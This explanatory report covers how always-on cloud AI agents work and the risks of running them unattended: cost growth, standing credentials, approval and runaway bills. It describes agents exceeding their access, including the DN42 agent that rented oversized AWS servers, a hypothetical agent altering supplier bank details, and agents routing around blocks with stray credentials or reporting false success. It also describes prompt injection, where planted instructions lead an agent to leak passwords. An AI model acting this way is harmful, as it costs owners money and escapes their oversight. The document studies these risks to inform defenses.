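# Always-on AI agents in the cloud and the operational risks of running them unattended

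## How an always-on cloud agent works

An always-on agent is an AI system that works for its owner indefinitely and starts tasks by itself, either on a timer or in response to an event such as an incoming email. A cloud agent runs on a remote computer, so it keeps working when the owner's laptop is closed. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for somebody to type, an always-on agent can read a message overnight, act on it, and report to its owner in the morning.

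Suppose a small design studio gives an agent access to its mailbox and billing software. Whenever a client signs off on a job, the agent prepares an invoice for the owner to check. Something similar happened with Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI launched in September 2026. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and held it for his approval.

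### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer describes some tools to it (search the mailbox, open a file, create a draft invoice) and wraps it in an ordinary program, the harness, which carries out the tool calls the model writes. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back so the model can choose its next step. This loop repeats until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call.

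Ordinary office automation also runs in steps, but a programmer fixes them beforehand, whereas in an agent the model chooses them. *You Don't Know AI Agents* (2026), an engineer's guide, makes this distinction. A fixed workflow for the studio might look for the word "approved" in a subject line and fill in a template. An agent can open the whole thread, find that the client approved the logo but not the website, look up the original quote, and bill for the logo. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody can write down in advance exactly what the agent will do.

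A model's context is everything it reads in one call. Providers bill for model use by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send the context again every time. The tenth call in a task therefore includes the results of the first nine, and the provider bills for those tokens again.

The session is the transcript of messages and tool calls in which the agent works. It is different from a user session, which is the time a person spends logged in, and it can continue when no user is logged in. At first, the session is nearly the same as the context, the text the model reads at once, but the two diverge because the model can only read a limited amount. When the transcript grows too long, the harness may replace older messages with a summary, and the originals are lost unless something has stored them. In Managed Agents,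 Anthropic's service for hosting customers' agents, the session is a log kept outside the context, and the harness can retrieve any part of it.

The loop has no built-in limit on the number of rounds. According to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a manual for the company's agent-building kit, a session doesn't time out on its own. A developer who wants a limit has to set a maximum number of tool-use rounds.

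### Chats, jobs and agents with no set end

The setup around an agent's loop determines what happens after the loop stops. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes three such setups in the history of one product. ChatGPT began as a place people opened when they needed an answer. ChatGPT Work then took on long jobs across apps and files. Dots remain after the user closes the chat.

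In the chat version of the studio's billing, the owner pastes in a client's email and asks for an invoice. Once she gets it, nothing more happens until she types again. In the background-job version, she asks for a list of all unbilled work from the last quarter and leaves the job running. It may take hours, but it ends when the list is finished. For this sort of work, Anthropic recommends a computing environment that exists only for the one task, and gives invoice and receipt extraction as an example.

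An agent that watches a mailbox never finishes its task, because new email keeps arriving. It runs until somebody switches it off or something breaks.

People use "long-running" for both of the last two, which causes some confusion. The essay *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days, perhaps calling the model thousands of times, from an agent whose identity outlives any single task, though it acknowledges that the categories overlap in practice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if its current behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, regardless of whether it "literally" runs every second. This broad definition includes a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions, even if a programmer is present whenever it works. A narrower sense, in which the agent also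 wakes without a user, is more useful for discussing the risks of running agents unattended, but many of the findings about stored state apply to both.

### One run, from event to sleep

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), acknowledges that the name is misleading. The agent feels always on to its user but spends most of its time asleep. It wakes for a stretch of work, which Anthropic calls a run, then goes back to sleep, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, says the agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently."

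A run has four steps: an event arrives, a session starts, the loop runs, and the run writes what happened into storage. Suppose a client in another time zone emails the studio at 2:10 a.m. to approve a brochure. The mail service sends the agent's server a webhook, an automatic web request that reports an event. The server starts a session and loads the agent's instructions, its notes about clients and the new email. The model requests the rest of the thread, then the original quote, then a draft invoice from the billing software, and finally writes a message to the owner. The run saves a record that the draft exists and a note that this client wants a purchase order number on every bill. The agent then sits idle, using no tokens, until the next event.

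A real run can be even smaller. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, Baeke (2026) describes a platform he built for his personal agents, which are awake for a few minutes a day. One agent wakes on a schedule at eight in the morning. It reads the index of its notes, fetches the news with one web request, writes a short briefing, stays awake for 120 seconds in case he replies, and goes back to sleep. The platform doesn't start a computer for this run because the agent doesn't need to run any commands.

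When an agent on Cloudflare's platform goes to sleep, its database and schedules survive, but it loses anything held only in working memory, along with running timers and unfinished web requests. The same happens if the platform crashes or restarts the agent in the middle of a task. The agent wakes as a fresh process that has to work out from stored records what it was doing. For example, if the studio's client promises to send a purchase order number by Friday, the model can't determine what to do with the number when it arrives unless something in storage explains it.

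Cloudflare lists three ways to rebuild the thread. The harness can replay the entire history, which is simple but uses the most tokens. It can save a short summary before sleeping ("waiting for the order number; add it to the draft"). Or the agent can keep a written plan and mark off its steps. Cloudflare considers this the most robust, because the agent can use the same plan to recover from an interruption and to show the model where it left off. A person can also inspect and approve the plan.

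### The five parts around the loop

Always-on agents use the same loop as other agents. According to Anthropic, they differ in five parts around that loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

**The event inbox.** Anthropic names two problems with letting every source of events call the agent directly. Two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. If the client approves the brochure and writes again a minute later to correct the price, two runs could each draft an invoice without having the other's draft in context. If the server is down when the approval arrives, the studio could fail to bill for the brochure.

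With an inbox, every source writes its events to a durable list, usually a database table, that records each event's status. A separate worker takes events from the list and starts the runs. In Baeke's version, a worker locks the waiting messages as it marks them "processing," and any second worker skips locked rows, so two workers can't take the same message. The list can also discard duplicates. Services that send webhooks may resend one if they don't receive confirmation that it arrived, and without a check for duplicates the client might be billed twice.

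If the agent crashes halfway through a run, the event stays in the inbox, but a new run that starts from the beginning may create a second draft. Cloudflare's remedy is to save a checkpoint before resource-intensive work and recover from the last one after a crash. According to its documentation, this isn't automatic, and the developer has to decide how each kind of task should recover.

**Timers.** Some wakings come from the clock. A schedule starts a particular task at a particular time, as when the studio's agent looks for overdue payments on the first of each month. A heartbeat is vaguer. It is a scheduled run in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention, and most of the time nothing does. A heartbeat every half hour makes 48 runs a day, including days on which no client writes. (Cloudflare uses "heartbeat" for something different, a signal that keeps a busy agent from being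 put to sleep.)

Much of what looks like initiative comes from timers. When an agent messages its owner unprompted about an unpaid bill, a timer has woken it and the model has found something to report. Dots do something similar when nobody has given them a task, looking through their owners' apps for ways to help. Agents can also set their own timers. When Baeke asked one of his agents for a reminder, it added an entry to the schedule, so the list of future runs can grow without a person editing it. His agents can also wake each other by sending messages. He caps the length of these chains at five because two agents could otherwise keep waking each other forever.

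**Memory.** Persistent memory means notes or files that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. Baeke's agents keep theirs as a small wiki. The index page goes into the context each time an agent wakes, and the agent opens other pages when it needs them. Baeke can read and correct the same pages, which is an advantage over memory that only the software can inspect. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent also carries other state, including open commitments, credentials, permissions and the conditions that wake it. They also describe how a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search over the notes ranks it higher. In the studio, an agent could still rely on a note that a client pays in euros after the client has moved to London.

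**Permissions** determine which accounts and tools the agent can use and which actions need the owner's approval. The studio's agent might read all mail and create drafts, but send nothing until the owner agrees. A developer can put such a rule in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or build it into the software so that the forbidden call fails. The OpenClaw project, which makes a free agent program, considers this one of the main differences between agent platforms. Whether the software enforces the rules is probably the more important question to ask about any product that advertises "permissions." For credentials, Anthropic advises developers to keep passwords and keys out of the agent's environment and have a separate proxy add them after a request leaves it. The agent can then use the billing software without holding the key, but it still has access to that software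 all night.

An always-on agent has to send its finished work to someone who isn't there. Baeke's platform delivers an agent's answer to a web page or to the messaging app Telegram. Dots report through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Owners can inspect a Dot's computer at any time, but those who don't will know only what the agent sent them.

### Where the agent runs

The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the agent's own machine can be modest because it only has to run the harness and the tools. Anthropic suggests starting with one processor, one gibibyte of memory and five gibibytes of disk per agent. It says a minimal setup costs about five cents an hour and that tokens typically cost at least ten times as much.

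One choice is a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and network connections. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, as does each copy of Muse, Meta's rival agent. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) reports that every session of Devin, the company's coding agent, gets its own virtual machine. When the agent has to wait, perhaps days for a colleague's review, the system saves the machine's memory, running programs and files, shuts it down, and later restores it exactly as it was. Cognition needed more than a year to build its virtual machines, but it sells the result to companies that might otherwise build their own, so it has a reason to overstate the difficulty. Microsoft now rents out a similar service, in preview, which Baeke's agents use.

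Containers are lighter than virtual machines because each one packages a program with its own files but shares the kernel with other containers on the same machine. Anthropic describes two patterns for running them. In one, the container stays up permanently, for example to run an email agent. In the other, it shuts down when idle and reloads its session from a store when work resumes. Google's Cloud Run offers instances that run for up to seven days and then restart.

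By default, agents built with Anthropic's kit keep their transcripts, memory files and working documents on the local disk, and lose them when the instance restarts. On such an instance, the studio's agent would lose its records of every client within a week unless its developer had stored them elsewhere. Anthropic supplies a connector that copies transcripts to outside storage, but it doesn't copy memory files. When a copy fails, the connector drops that batch, emits an error message and lets the agent continue, so someone has to read the error messages to notice the loss.

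On Cloudflare, an agent is a name and a small database, and the platform gives it computing power only when an event comes in. If each of 10,000 agents is active one percent of the time, about 100 are running at any moment, whereas the conventional design would keep 10,000 machines or containers running.

All these providers serve many customers and need to keep them apart. Cognition argues against containers on the grounds that agents write and run their own code, and one compromised session on a shared kernel can reach the files, credentials and connections of all the others. This is slightly overstated, since the code first has to break out of its container, but the worry is reasonable because agents run so much unpredictable code. Data can also leak without a break-out or an attacker. Anthropic warns that when several customers share one container, settings and memory files from one can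 load into another's session, so one studio's day rates could turn up in a competitor's invoice. Telling the software to ignore settings files doesn't fully prevent this, because the agent's automatic notes still load unless the developer turns them off separately.

OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine, is off by default. According to the OpenClaw documentation, operators should treat one gateway, the process that receives messages and routes them to agents, as a single zone of trust. Customers who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

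### The products

OpenClaw also started the current wave of always-on agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and it became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its owners talk to it through messaging apps. It typically runs on their own computers, which limits how much its record can show about cloud agents. The loop, the timers and the memory work in much the same way, but a personal machine holds different files and shares its network with different machines. OpenClaw's main open-source rival is Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research.

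The large companies followed within the year. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents in a public beta, along with vaults for keys that the agent never sees in readable form (Tech Times, *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults*, 2026). Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8. OpenAI began rolling out Dots to paying subscribers on September 29, with connections to more than 4,000 apps and an automatic check on sensitive actions. Anthropic also has a personal agent in research preview, offered for inboxes, calendars and follow-ups (Anthropic, *Claude Duet*), which is roughly the studio's use.

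Most of the technology behind always-on agents is not new. Conffab's *Beyond Forgetful Bots* summarises a 2026 conference talk that traced the design back to the Unix systems of the 1970s and remarked that many of the building blocks were already familiar. Anthropic attributes the design's revival to the models, which it says have become cheaper and better at judging when to check in with the user. The claim about judgment comes from a company that sells the models. To support the claim about cost, Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with a 40 percent saving on typical work.

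## What changes in theory when nobody is logged in

When the owner of the design studio does her own invoicing, she logs in to the billing software, works for an hour and logs out. Her presence provides four controls, even though she probably isn't thinking about safety. She notices if something goes wrong. The work stops when she closes the laptop. The software asks for her password again the next morning, so nobody keeps access by default. And she looks at each invoice before sending it, so a client with a complaint knows whom to call.

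An always-on agent has none of these unless somebody builds a replacement. Arithmetic and a close look at the design can show many of the consequences without incident data.

### Sessions without a natural end

A chat rarely costs much by itself, because each exchange waits for a person, who eventually gets an answer or gives up. An agent's loop doesn't wait for anyone, and because each call re-sends the earlier results, the cost of a session grows much faster than its length.

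Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, work out how fast. Their paper is about attacks that inflate an agent's bill, but the formula also describes ordinary sessions. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more. The first call reads P tokens, the next reads P + T, the one after that P + 2T. Over N calls, the total is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The model reads the starting prompt N times, which gives the first term. It reads the first tool result N − 1 times, the next result N − 2 times, and so on, which gives the second term.

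Suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, each call adds a 2,000-token tool result, and each new call resends the prompt and all earlier results. Twenty calls use 480,000 tokens, of which 100,000 are for the prompt and 380,000 for tool results. Two hundred calls use 40.8 million, which is 85 times as many tokens for ten times the calls. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the bill rises from $2.40 to $204.

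The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which also go back into the context, so it tends to understate the total. But it also assumes that the context can keep growing. By the 200th call the model would be reading 403,000 tokens, and not every model accepts that many. With a limit of 200,000, the harness would have to cut something before the 99th call. If it removed only enough old material to stay under the limit, the total would stop growing quadratically, but the model would still read nearly 200,000 tokens on every further call for as long as the session ran.

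Two common ways to reduce the cost are caching and having the harness summarise old results. With caching, the provider saves its processing of the start of the context and charges less when the next call begins with identical text. Anthropic's Managed Agents has both built in, according to the independent notes *Claude Managed Agents*. The table assumes either that cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price or that the harness writes a 2,000-token summary after every 20 calls. The last column includes the cost of reading the old material to summarise it.

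| Calls in one session | No savings | With caching (full-price equivalent) | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480,000 | 86,700 | 480,000 |
| 200 | 40.8 million | 4.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Growth in cost | 85 times | 51 times | 12 times |

Caching makes the bill much smaller but doesn't change how it grows with session length, so a long enough session still becomes expensive. Providers also keep cached text only for a limited time, so an agent that sleeps between calls may be billed at full price when it wakes. Summarising the history makes the bill grow roughly in proportion to session length, at the risk of losing something the task needs. Zhang and colleagues tested both summarising the history and deleting it outright on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. Summaries were enough for 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with another, while only two tasks worked with each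 provider after deletion.

They also found that keeping the raw history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent after cache discounts. That increase is small compared with the table's figures for 200 calls. The formula predicts a small added cost for short sessions and a huge one for long sessions, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of a session that fails to end.

The number of calls per session matters more than the number per month. Two hundred calls use 40.8 million tokens in one session but 4.8 million when split into ten sessions of 20. An agent that starts a fresh session for each email should therefore stay fairly cheap, as long as each session finishes. Costs climb when a tool keeps failing and the agent keeps retrying, or when a developer feeds every event into one endless transcript. An attacker can also raise them deliberately in a denial-of-wallet attack,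 which makes the victim pay for unwanted computation. Somebody who controls a service the agent already uses can pad its results and add a request to fetch the next page, which raises both T and N. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some sessions read thousands of times as much as their first call.

### The price of checking

An always-on agent also costs money when there is nothing to do. It costs nothing while asleep, but each heartbeat uses tokens. If the agent wakes every 30 minutes and reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and tool descriptions, it uses 960,000 tokens a day before doing any work. At the same illustrative price, that is $4.80 a day, or about $1,750 a year. One owner may not mind that, but a company that gives an agent to each of 1,000 employees pays $4,800 a day for checks that may find nothing.

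These figures assume that each heartbeat starts with a clean context. If all 336 heartbeats in a week instead shared one session, and each added 500 tokens to it, they would use about 35 million tokens rather than 6.7 million. The agent would have done no work in either case, and the shared session would use even more tokens the following week.

A cheaper design has an ordinary program look for new mail or overdue bills and call the model only if it finds some. This saves a lot of money, but the agent then reacts only to conditions a programmer anticipated. Part of the appeal of a heartbeat is that the model might notice something nobody listed, and an owner who wants that has to pay for many checks that find nothing.

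### Nobody to notice

A person at the keyboard is a crude but quick way to detect failures. When nobody is logged in, a failure lasts for the time it takes somebody or something to detect it, plus the time it takes to stop the agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, puts monitoring and shutting down in separate stages, each with its own preparations. The guidance is mainly for laboratories that train and test highly capable agents, though the agencies add that it may also apply to companies deploying them. The separation makes sense for a small studio too, because an owner who sees an alert on her phone still has to find the right account and the button that stops the agent.

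The loss from a failure is roughly

spending rate × (detection delay + stopping delay)

An agent with a context of 400,000 tokens could spend $300 an hour on ordinary model calls. At $5 per million tokens and with no caching, each call costs $2, so one call every 24 seconds is enough to reach that rate. A combined delay of ten minutes then costs $50, and one of 24 hours costs $7,200. If the failure begins at six on Friday evening and somebody finds it at nine on Monday morning, the bill is $18,900.

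In the weekend example, detecting the problem sooner saves much more than stopping the agent faster. Cutting the stopping time from an hour to a minute saves $295, while an automatic check that detects the problem within ten minutes prevents nearly all of the loss.

All this assumes that the agent spends at a constant rate, and often it won't. If the failure is one long session with a growing context, each call costs more than the last, and doubling the delay can nearly quadruple the loss. If agents start other agents, the cost can grow even faster. For example, if each copy costs a dollar an hour and the number of copies doubles every hour, the first ten hours cost $1,023, including $512 for the tenth. Assuming a constant rate can also overstate the loss, because a provider's rate limit or a declined card may stop the spending before anybody notices.

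The rate of spending also tends to affect how long it takes someone to notice. A sudden $300 an hour stands out on a small company's bill, but $2 an hour may not, and over 90 days it adds up to $4,320.

The formula is useful for runaway cost, meaning spending that grows because nothing in the system ends the activity behind it. It is much less useful for misuse of access, and it does not apply to some failures. If the agent deletes the client archive, for example, it does all the damage in the first second. Delay still matters, but because backups expire and people make decisions based on the damaged records.

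### Access that stays open

When the studio's owner logs in, the billing software gives her browser a temporary pass. After some hours the pass expires and she has to prove who she is again, perhaps with a code from her phone. This is a nuisance, but it means access lapses unless somebody renews it, so if she sells the business or loses the laptop, the old login soon stops working.

An agent running at 2:10 a.m. can't rely on its user to enter a login code, so it needs standing access, meaning permission or credentials that remain usable while the person who granted them is away. The simplest kind is a long-lived API key, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on identity for AI agents, explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone with a copy can call the service, often with broad rights. People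 leave copies in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a key that lasts a year for up to 8,760 times as long as a pass that lasts an hour.

Delegated access is better. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to read your calendar" screens, the owner approves a particular set of permissions and the service issues an access token, a credential unrelated to the tokens a model reads. The owner never shares her password, and she can revoke the agent's access without affecting her own. The service can restrict the access token to specific actions, such as reading mail or creating draft invoices. NIST recommends narrow, short-lived access tokens and points to an extension that ties each one to its rightful holder, so that a stolen copy is useless without a separate secret.

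The term "short-lived" can be a little misleading, though. An access token may expire after an hour, while the agent's software holds a second credential, a refresh token, that it can repeatedly exchange for new access tokens. The short expiry limits what a thief can do with one stolen access token, but it doesn't require the owner to approve access again. If she clicked "allow" in March and forgot about it, the agent may still be reading her mail in November.

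The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, argues that access systems built for long-lived human accounts suit agents badly because agents come and go quickly, and it proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity. That fits an agent created for one task, but an always-on agent may stay in service longer than some employees. The idea still works if credentials last only for a single run. A separate service issues them when the agent wakes and lets them expire when it goes back to sleep. That service then has the standing access, but the owner has one place to set rules and turn everything off.

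### Whose name is on the action

An agent can act under its owner's identity or its own. Using the owner's login is quick to set up, and NIST reports that people commonly do it with both personal and company credentials. But if the studio's agent sends a client the wrong bill from the owner's account, the log names her as the sender. She can't easily prove otherwise, and the billing company can't block the agent without blocking her. NIST's remedy is a separate identity for each agent, with its own credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

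Giving an agent its own identity leaves open how much it may do. Suppose a large firm gives an assistant its own account with access to every project, so that it can help everybody. A junior employee who can't open the payroll folder might ask the assistant to summarise it. An "on-behalf-of" credential can prevent this by limiting the agent to what the person making the request could do directly. This works well when a logged-in user makes the request, but the request at 2:10 a.m. is an email from a client, who has no rights in the studio's systems. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose authority the agent uses when no user has asked for anything.

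Agents can also keep running after they are no longer needed. A company usually disables an employee's login when she leaves, which stops any agent that depends on it, possibly in the middle of something important. To avoid this, a team may put the agent on a shared account. The agent then keeps running on schedule, with a working key, after everyone who remembers its purpose has left. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could do the same for agents, but someone would still have to notice that the agent was no longer needed.

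In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines how these weaknesses could combine. A team in a hurry connects a purchasing agent to an existing account with broad permissions. The agent reads requests and places orders unattended. After two weeks, auditors find contracts renewed at outdated prices and purchases beyond anyone's delegated authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix," and the finance system approved the change automatically. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Every step uses valid credentials, so a password check would have caught none of them. Bradshaw proposes giving each agent a named sponsor, a limited mandate and a declared level of autonomy.

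On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting AI agents. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and tightly limited privileges.

The detailed technical guidance is less far along. NIST released the paper by Booth and colleagues as a draft to get advice, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) came out in October. On the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still invites comments and lists a project description as a future step. ("SI," for super intelligence,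 is now the US government's term for AI.) A company that gives an agent standing access today therefore has sound general principles to follow, but no finished NIST practice guide for agents.

### What an agent inherits from its surroundings

Even a careful list of permissions can miss some of what an agent is able to do. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) analyses cloud-hosted agents under deliberately mild assumptions: the agent is benign but fallible, attackers can reach it only through material it reads, and the servers work as designed. Goel attributes most of the danger to agents having more authority than their task requires. Some of this authority is "ambient," meaning it comes with the environment. If a server stores a password for the customer database, any program the agent starts there may be able to use that password, even though nobody decided to give it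 to the agent.

The paper sorts the risks into six overlapping kinds. An agent may have tools it doesn't need, or inherit permissions from the environment it runs in (ambient authority). It may leak secrets indirectly, such as through an error log, or change a file or setting that affects later work. It may follow hostile instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). Several steps that are harmless on their own may also cause harm together. Lasting changes probably deserve the most attention in an always-on agent, because a mistake in Monday's notes can affect Tuesday's run without anyone having checked either.

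Goel works through three scenarios, none of which requires a software flaw. In the first, a coding agent needs to run commands, and its environment contains passwords. An instruction planted in a project's documentation gets it to run a command that sends those passwords to an attacker. In the second, an agent runs in a locked-down container but can trigger the system that tests and releases software. That system has far broader rights, so the agent can change the live product without leaving its container. In the third, the company-wide assistant can open files its users can't.

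Goel measured four of the risks in a small experiment. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had tools to read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a software pipeline. It went through each of four test situations ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need or by exposing a secret.

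| Test situation | Defence | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful tools than the task needs | Allow only listed tools | 40% | 0% |
| Hostile instructions in a file | Filter the content | 90% | 50% |
| Secrets in the environment | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Pipeline script that sends secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

The agent still completed its task in every run of the last three situations. In the first situation, its success rate fell from 70 to 60 percent. Filtering was by far the slowest defence, adding almost 54 minutes to the running time because the agent kept trying to work around the filtered material.

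Goel says the rates apply only to this setup and shouldn't be read as estimates for agents in use. The situations are synthetic and involve a single model. Some results also follow almost directly from the design, since an agent can't leak a secret that is no longer there. Still, it is useful to know that the defences that took something away from the agent worked better than the one that tried to separate good text from bad.

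Ten clean runs are also weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough to run unattended, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Even at a 1 percent failure rate, an agent that wakes 48 times a day has a 38 percent chance of failing at least once each day, if the runs are independent. The experiment didn't compare supervised with unsupervised agents, so it can't show how a user's absence changes the risk. The analysis of inherited authority can be applied to always-on agents with more confidence, because it depends on what the server contains and not on who is watching.

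### Approval when nobody answers

The obvious replacement for the missing person is a rule that the agent must ask for approval before doing anything important. Goel rates human approval as strong on security but poor on speed and autonomy. The speed problem becomes acute at night. The agent can wait until morning, but then the owner loses much of the benefit of leaving it on. It can abandon the task. It can go ahead if nobody replies, but then the rule doesn't prevent unapproved actions. Or the company can pay somebody to be on call.

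Waiting for approval is usually the sensible choice for the studio, but the order can change in the meantime. Suppose the agent drafts the brochure invoice at 2:10 a.m., the client writes at 3:00 to change the order, and the owner approves the draft at 9:00. The draft was correct when the agent asked for approval, but it no longer matches the order. A careful system would check again for changes just before sending it.

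Frequent questions also wear people down. Anthropic's Ashley Zlatinov warned, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that agents that ask before every access will cause "consent fatigue," with a request arriving every 15 or 20 seconds. An overnight queue may be worse than a live one, because the owner wasn't there to see why each question arose. NIST compares the problem to attacks that send people login prompts until they approve one to make them stop. It mentions "flight plans" as one possible solution, in which the person approves a planned set of actions beforehand. This suits routine billing better than a strange email in the middle of the night, which a plan is unlikely to cover.

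Besides catching mistakes, approval establishes who answers for an action. If the owner agreed in March that the agent could send any bill under $500, she is responsible for that rule, but she never judged the particular bill that went wrong in November. Logs can show which agent acted and under whose permission, but they can't make up for the fact that nobody judged that bill.

### Scheduled jobs have run unattended for decades

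A systems administrator might find all this familiar. Companies have long run backups and payroll at night with scheduled jobs that start without a person. These jobs log in with service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. Nobody watches the jobs, their access doesn't lapse when an employee goes home, and forgotten ones can run for years. NIST largely agrees, describing shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad permissions as the same problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. Runaway bills aren't new either. Zhang and colleagues credit the formal definition of denial of wallet to earlier work on ordinary cloud software.

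The objection is correct about much of the risk. A loop that calls a paid service all weekend costs money whether or not a language model wrote the calls, and the delay formula applies unchanged. Many remedies therefore already exist. An operator can give an agent a time limit, restrict its account, and send an alert when it fails, as with any other job.

Unlike a conventional scheduled job, an AI agent chooses its own actions. A nightly billing job might read one table, apply a fixed rule and write to another, so an engineer can inspect the code and grant exactly those two permissions. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this principle, called "least privilege," when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. In practice, the agent's permissions have to cover everything it might reasonably do, which is more than it needs on any given night.

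The material an agent reads can also change what it does. If a client's email contains the sentence "send me all your other clients' rates," an agent may treat it as a request, whereas an ordinary billing job would store or ignore it. Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap quoted by IAPP, gives the example of an agent that reads its owner's calendar, where anyone can place text by sending an invitation.

Agents also fail differently from scheduled jobs. A scheduled job that lacks permission normally stops with an error. An agent may try another route, and NIST warns that this can include using forgotten credentials it comes across. This persistence is helpful when a website is briefly down but dangerous when access was blocked deliberately. An agent's failures are also harder to detect. A nightly backup that usually takes ten minutes is easy to spot when it takes three hours, whereas an agent's work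 varies from day to day, and a run that went badly can end with a well-written message reporting success.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, argues that an abandoned agent is worse than an abandoned service account because it can still make decisions. An abandoned scheduled job is a fairer comparison because it also keeps acting. Someone who finds the job can work out from its code what it has been doing, since it repeats the same action, but they would need a record of every run to work out what an agent has been doing.

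Flexibility can also prevent harm. A fixed job will send the same bill twice if two records match its rule, while an agent might notice the duplicate and ask about it. Developers can also combine the two designs in one task. The studio could have a model interpret the client's email and use ordinary code to calculate the total, refuse any bill above a set amount, and end the run after 20 calls. Those limits would hold even if the model misread the email.

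## Case reports of runaway bills

In May 2026, someone gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to map a hobbyist network. About a day later, the bill had reached $6,531.30. This is the best-documented runaway bill so far because a member of the network followed the agent's activity and published a write-up with chat logs.

### The DN42 agent

Members of the network, called DN42, use it to practise the techniques internet providers use to connect their networks. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent posted a request on May 9 on the site where members register. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in shared repositories, so it asked an administrator to register on its behalf. It also said it had a deadline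 because the Amazon Web Services (AWS) key its user had provided would expire the following week.

The members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it couldn't write code without its user's explicit permission, someone told it to ask for permission. It later submitted a registration of its own.

The agent at first followed its rule about code, but it seems to have had no comparable rule about money. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it used the AWS account to rent five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, and added load balancers and other services. The plan was to scan DN42 at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have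 done the job.

The agent had described all this equipment in a template, a file that lists what AWS should create. It then applied the template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the whole set. The equipment was far too big and there were several sets of it, so the effects of the two mistakes multiplied.

Scanning is fairly common on DN42. According to Lan Tian's post, members customarily announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable. Members were discussing the agent by 8:47 on the first morning, and one said that an agent on the loose still needs a babysitter. Once its plans became clear, though, several members set out to waste its tokens and AWS budget. For example, they asked it to calculate how long it would take to scan one block of DN42's addresses. The block contains 2^120 addresses, so scanning a billion a second would take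 about 42 billion billion years.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, having noticed the problem when AWS charged the card. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in the post's title is probably an exaggeration.

The original charge works out to $272 an hour. At that rate, another week would have cost about $46,000. Giving the agent a key with an expiry date was sensible, but a week was far too long to limit the spending.

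The case has some weaknesses as evidence. Lan Tian saw the agent's messages directly but didn't own the AWS account, so the details of the spending depend on what the agent and its operator disclosed. One member suspected a scam from the start. The members' interference, which resembles a denial-of-wallet attack, also makes it hard to say how much of the bill the agent would have run up by itself. The agent was responsible for the oversized servers and the repeated template, but the members may have added to the network charges and kept it busy for longer.

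The agent also had a single job with a deadline, so it wasn't strictly an always-on agent. But the bill was possible because the agent worked unattended and had standing access to a service that charges by use. An always-on agent with the same access could run up a similar bill at any time.

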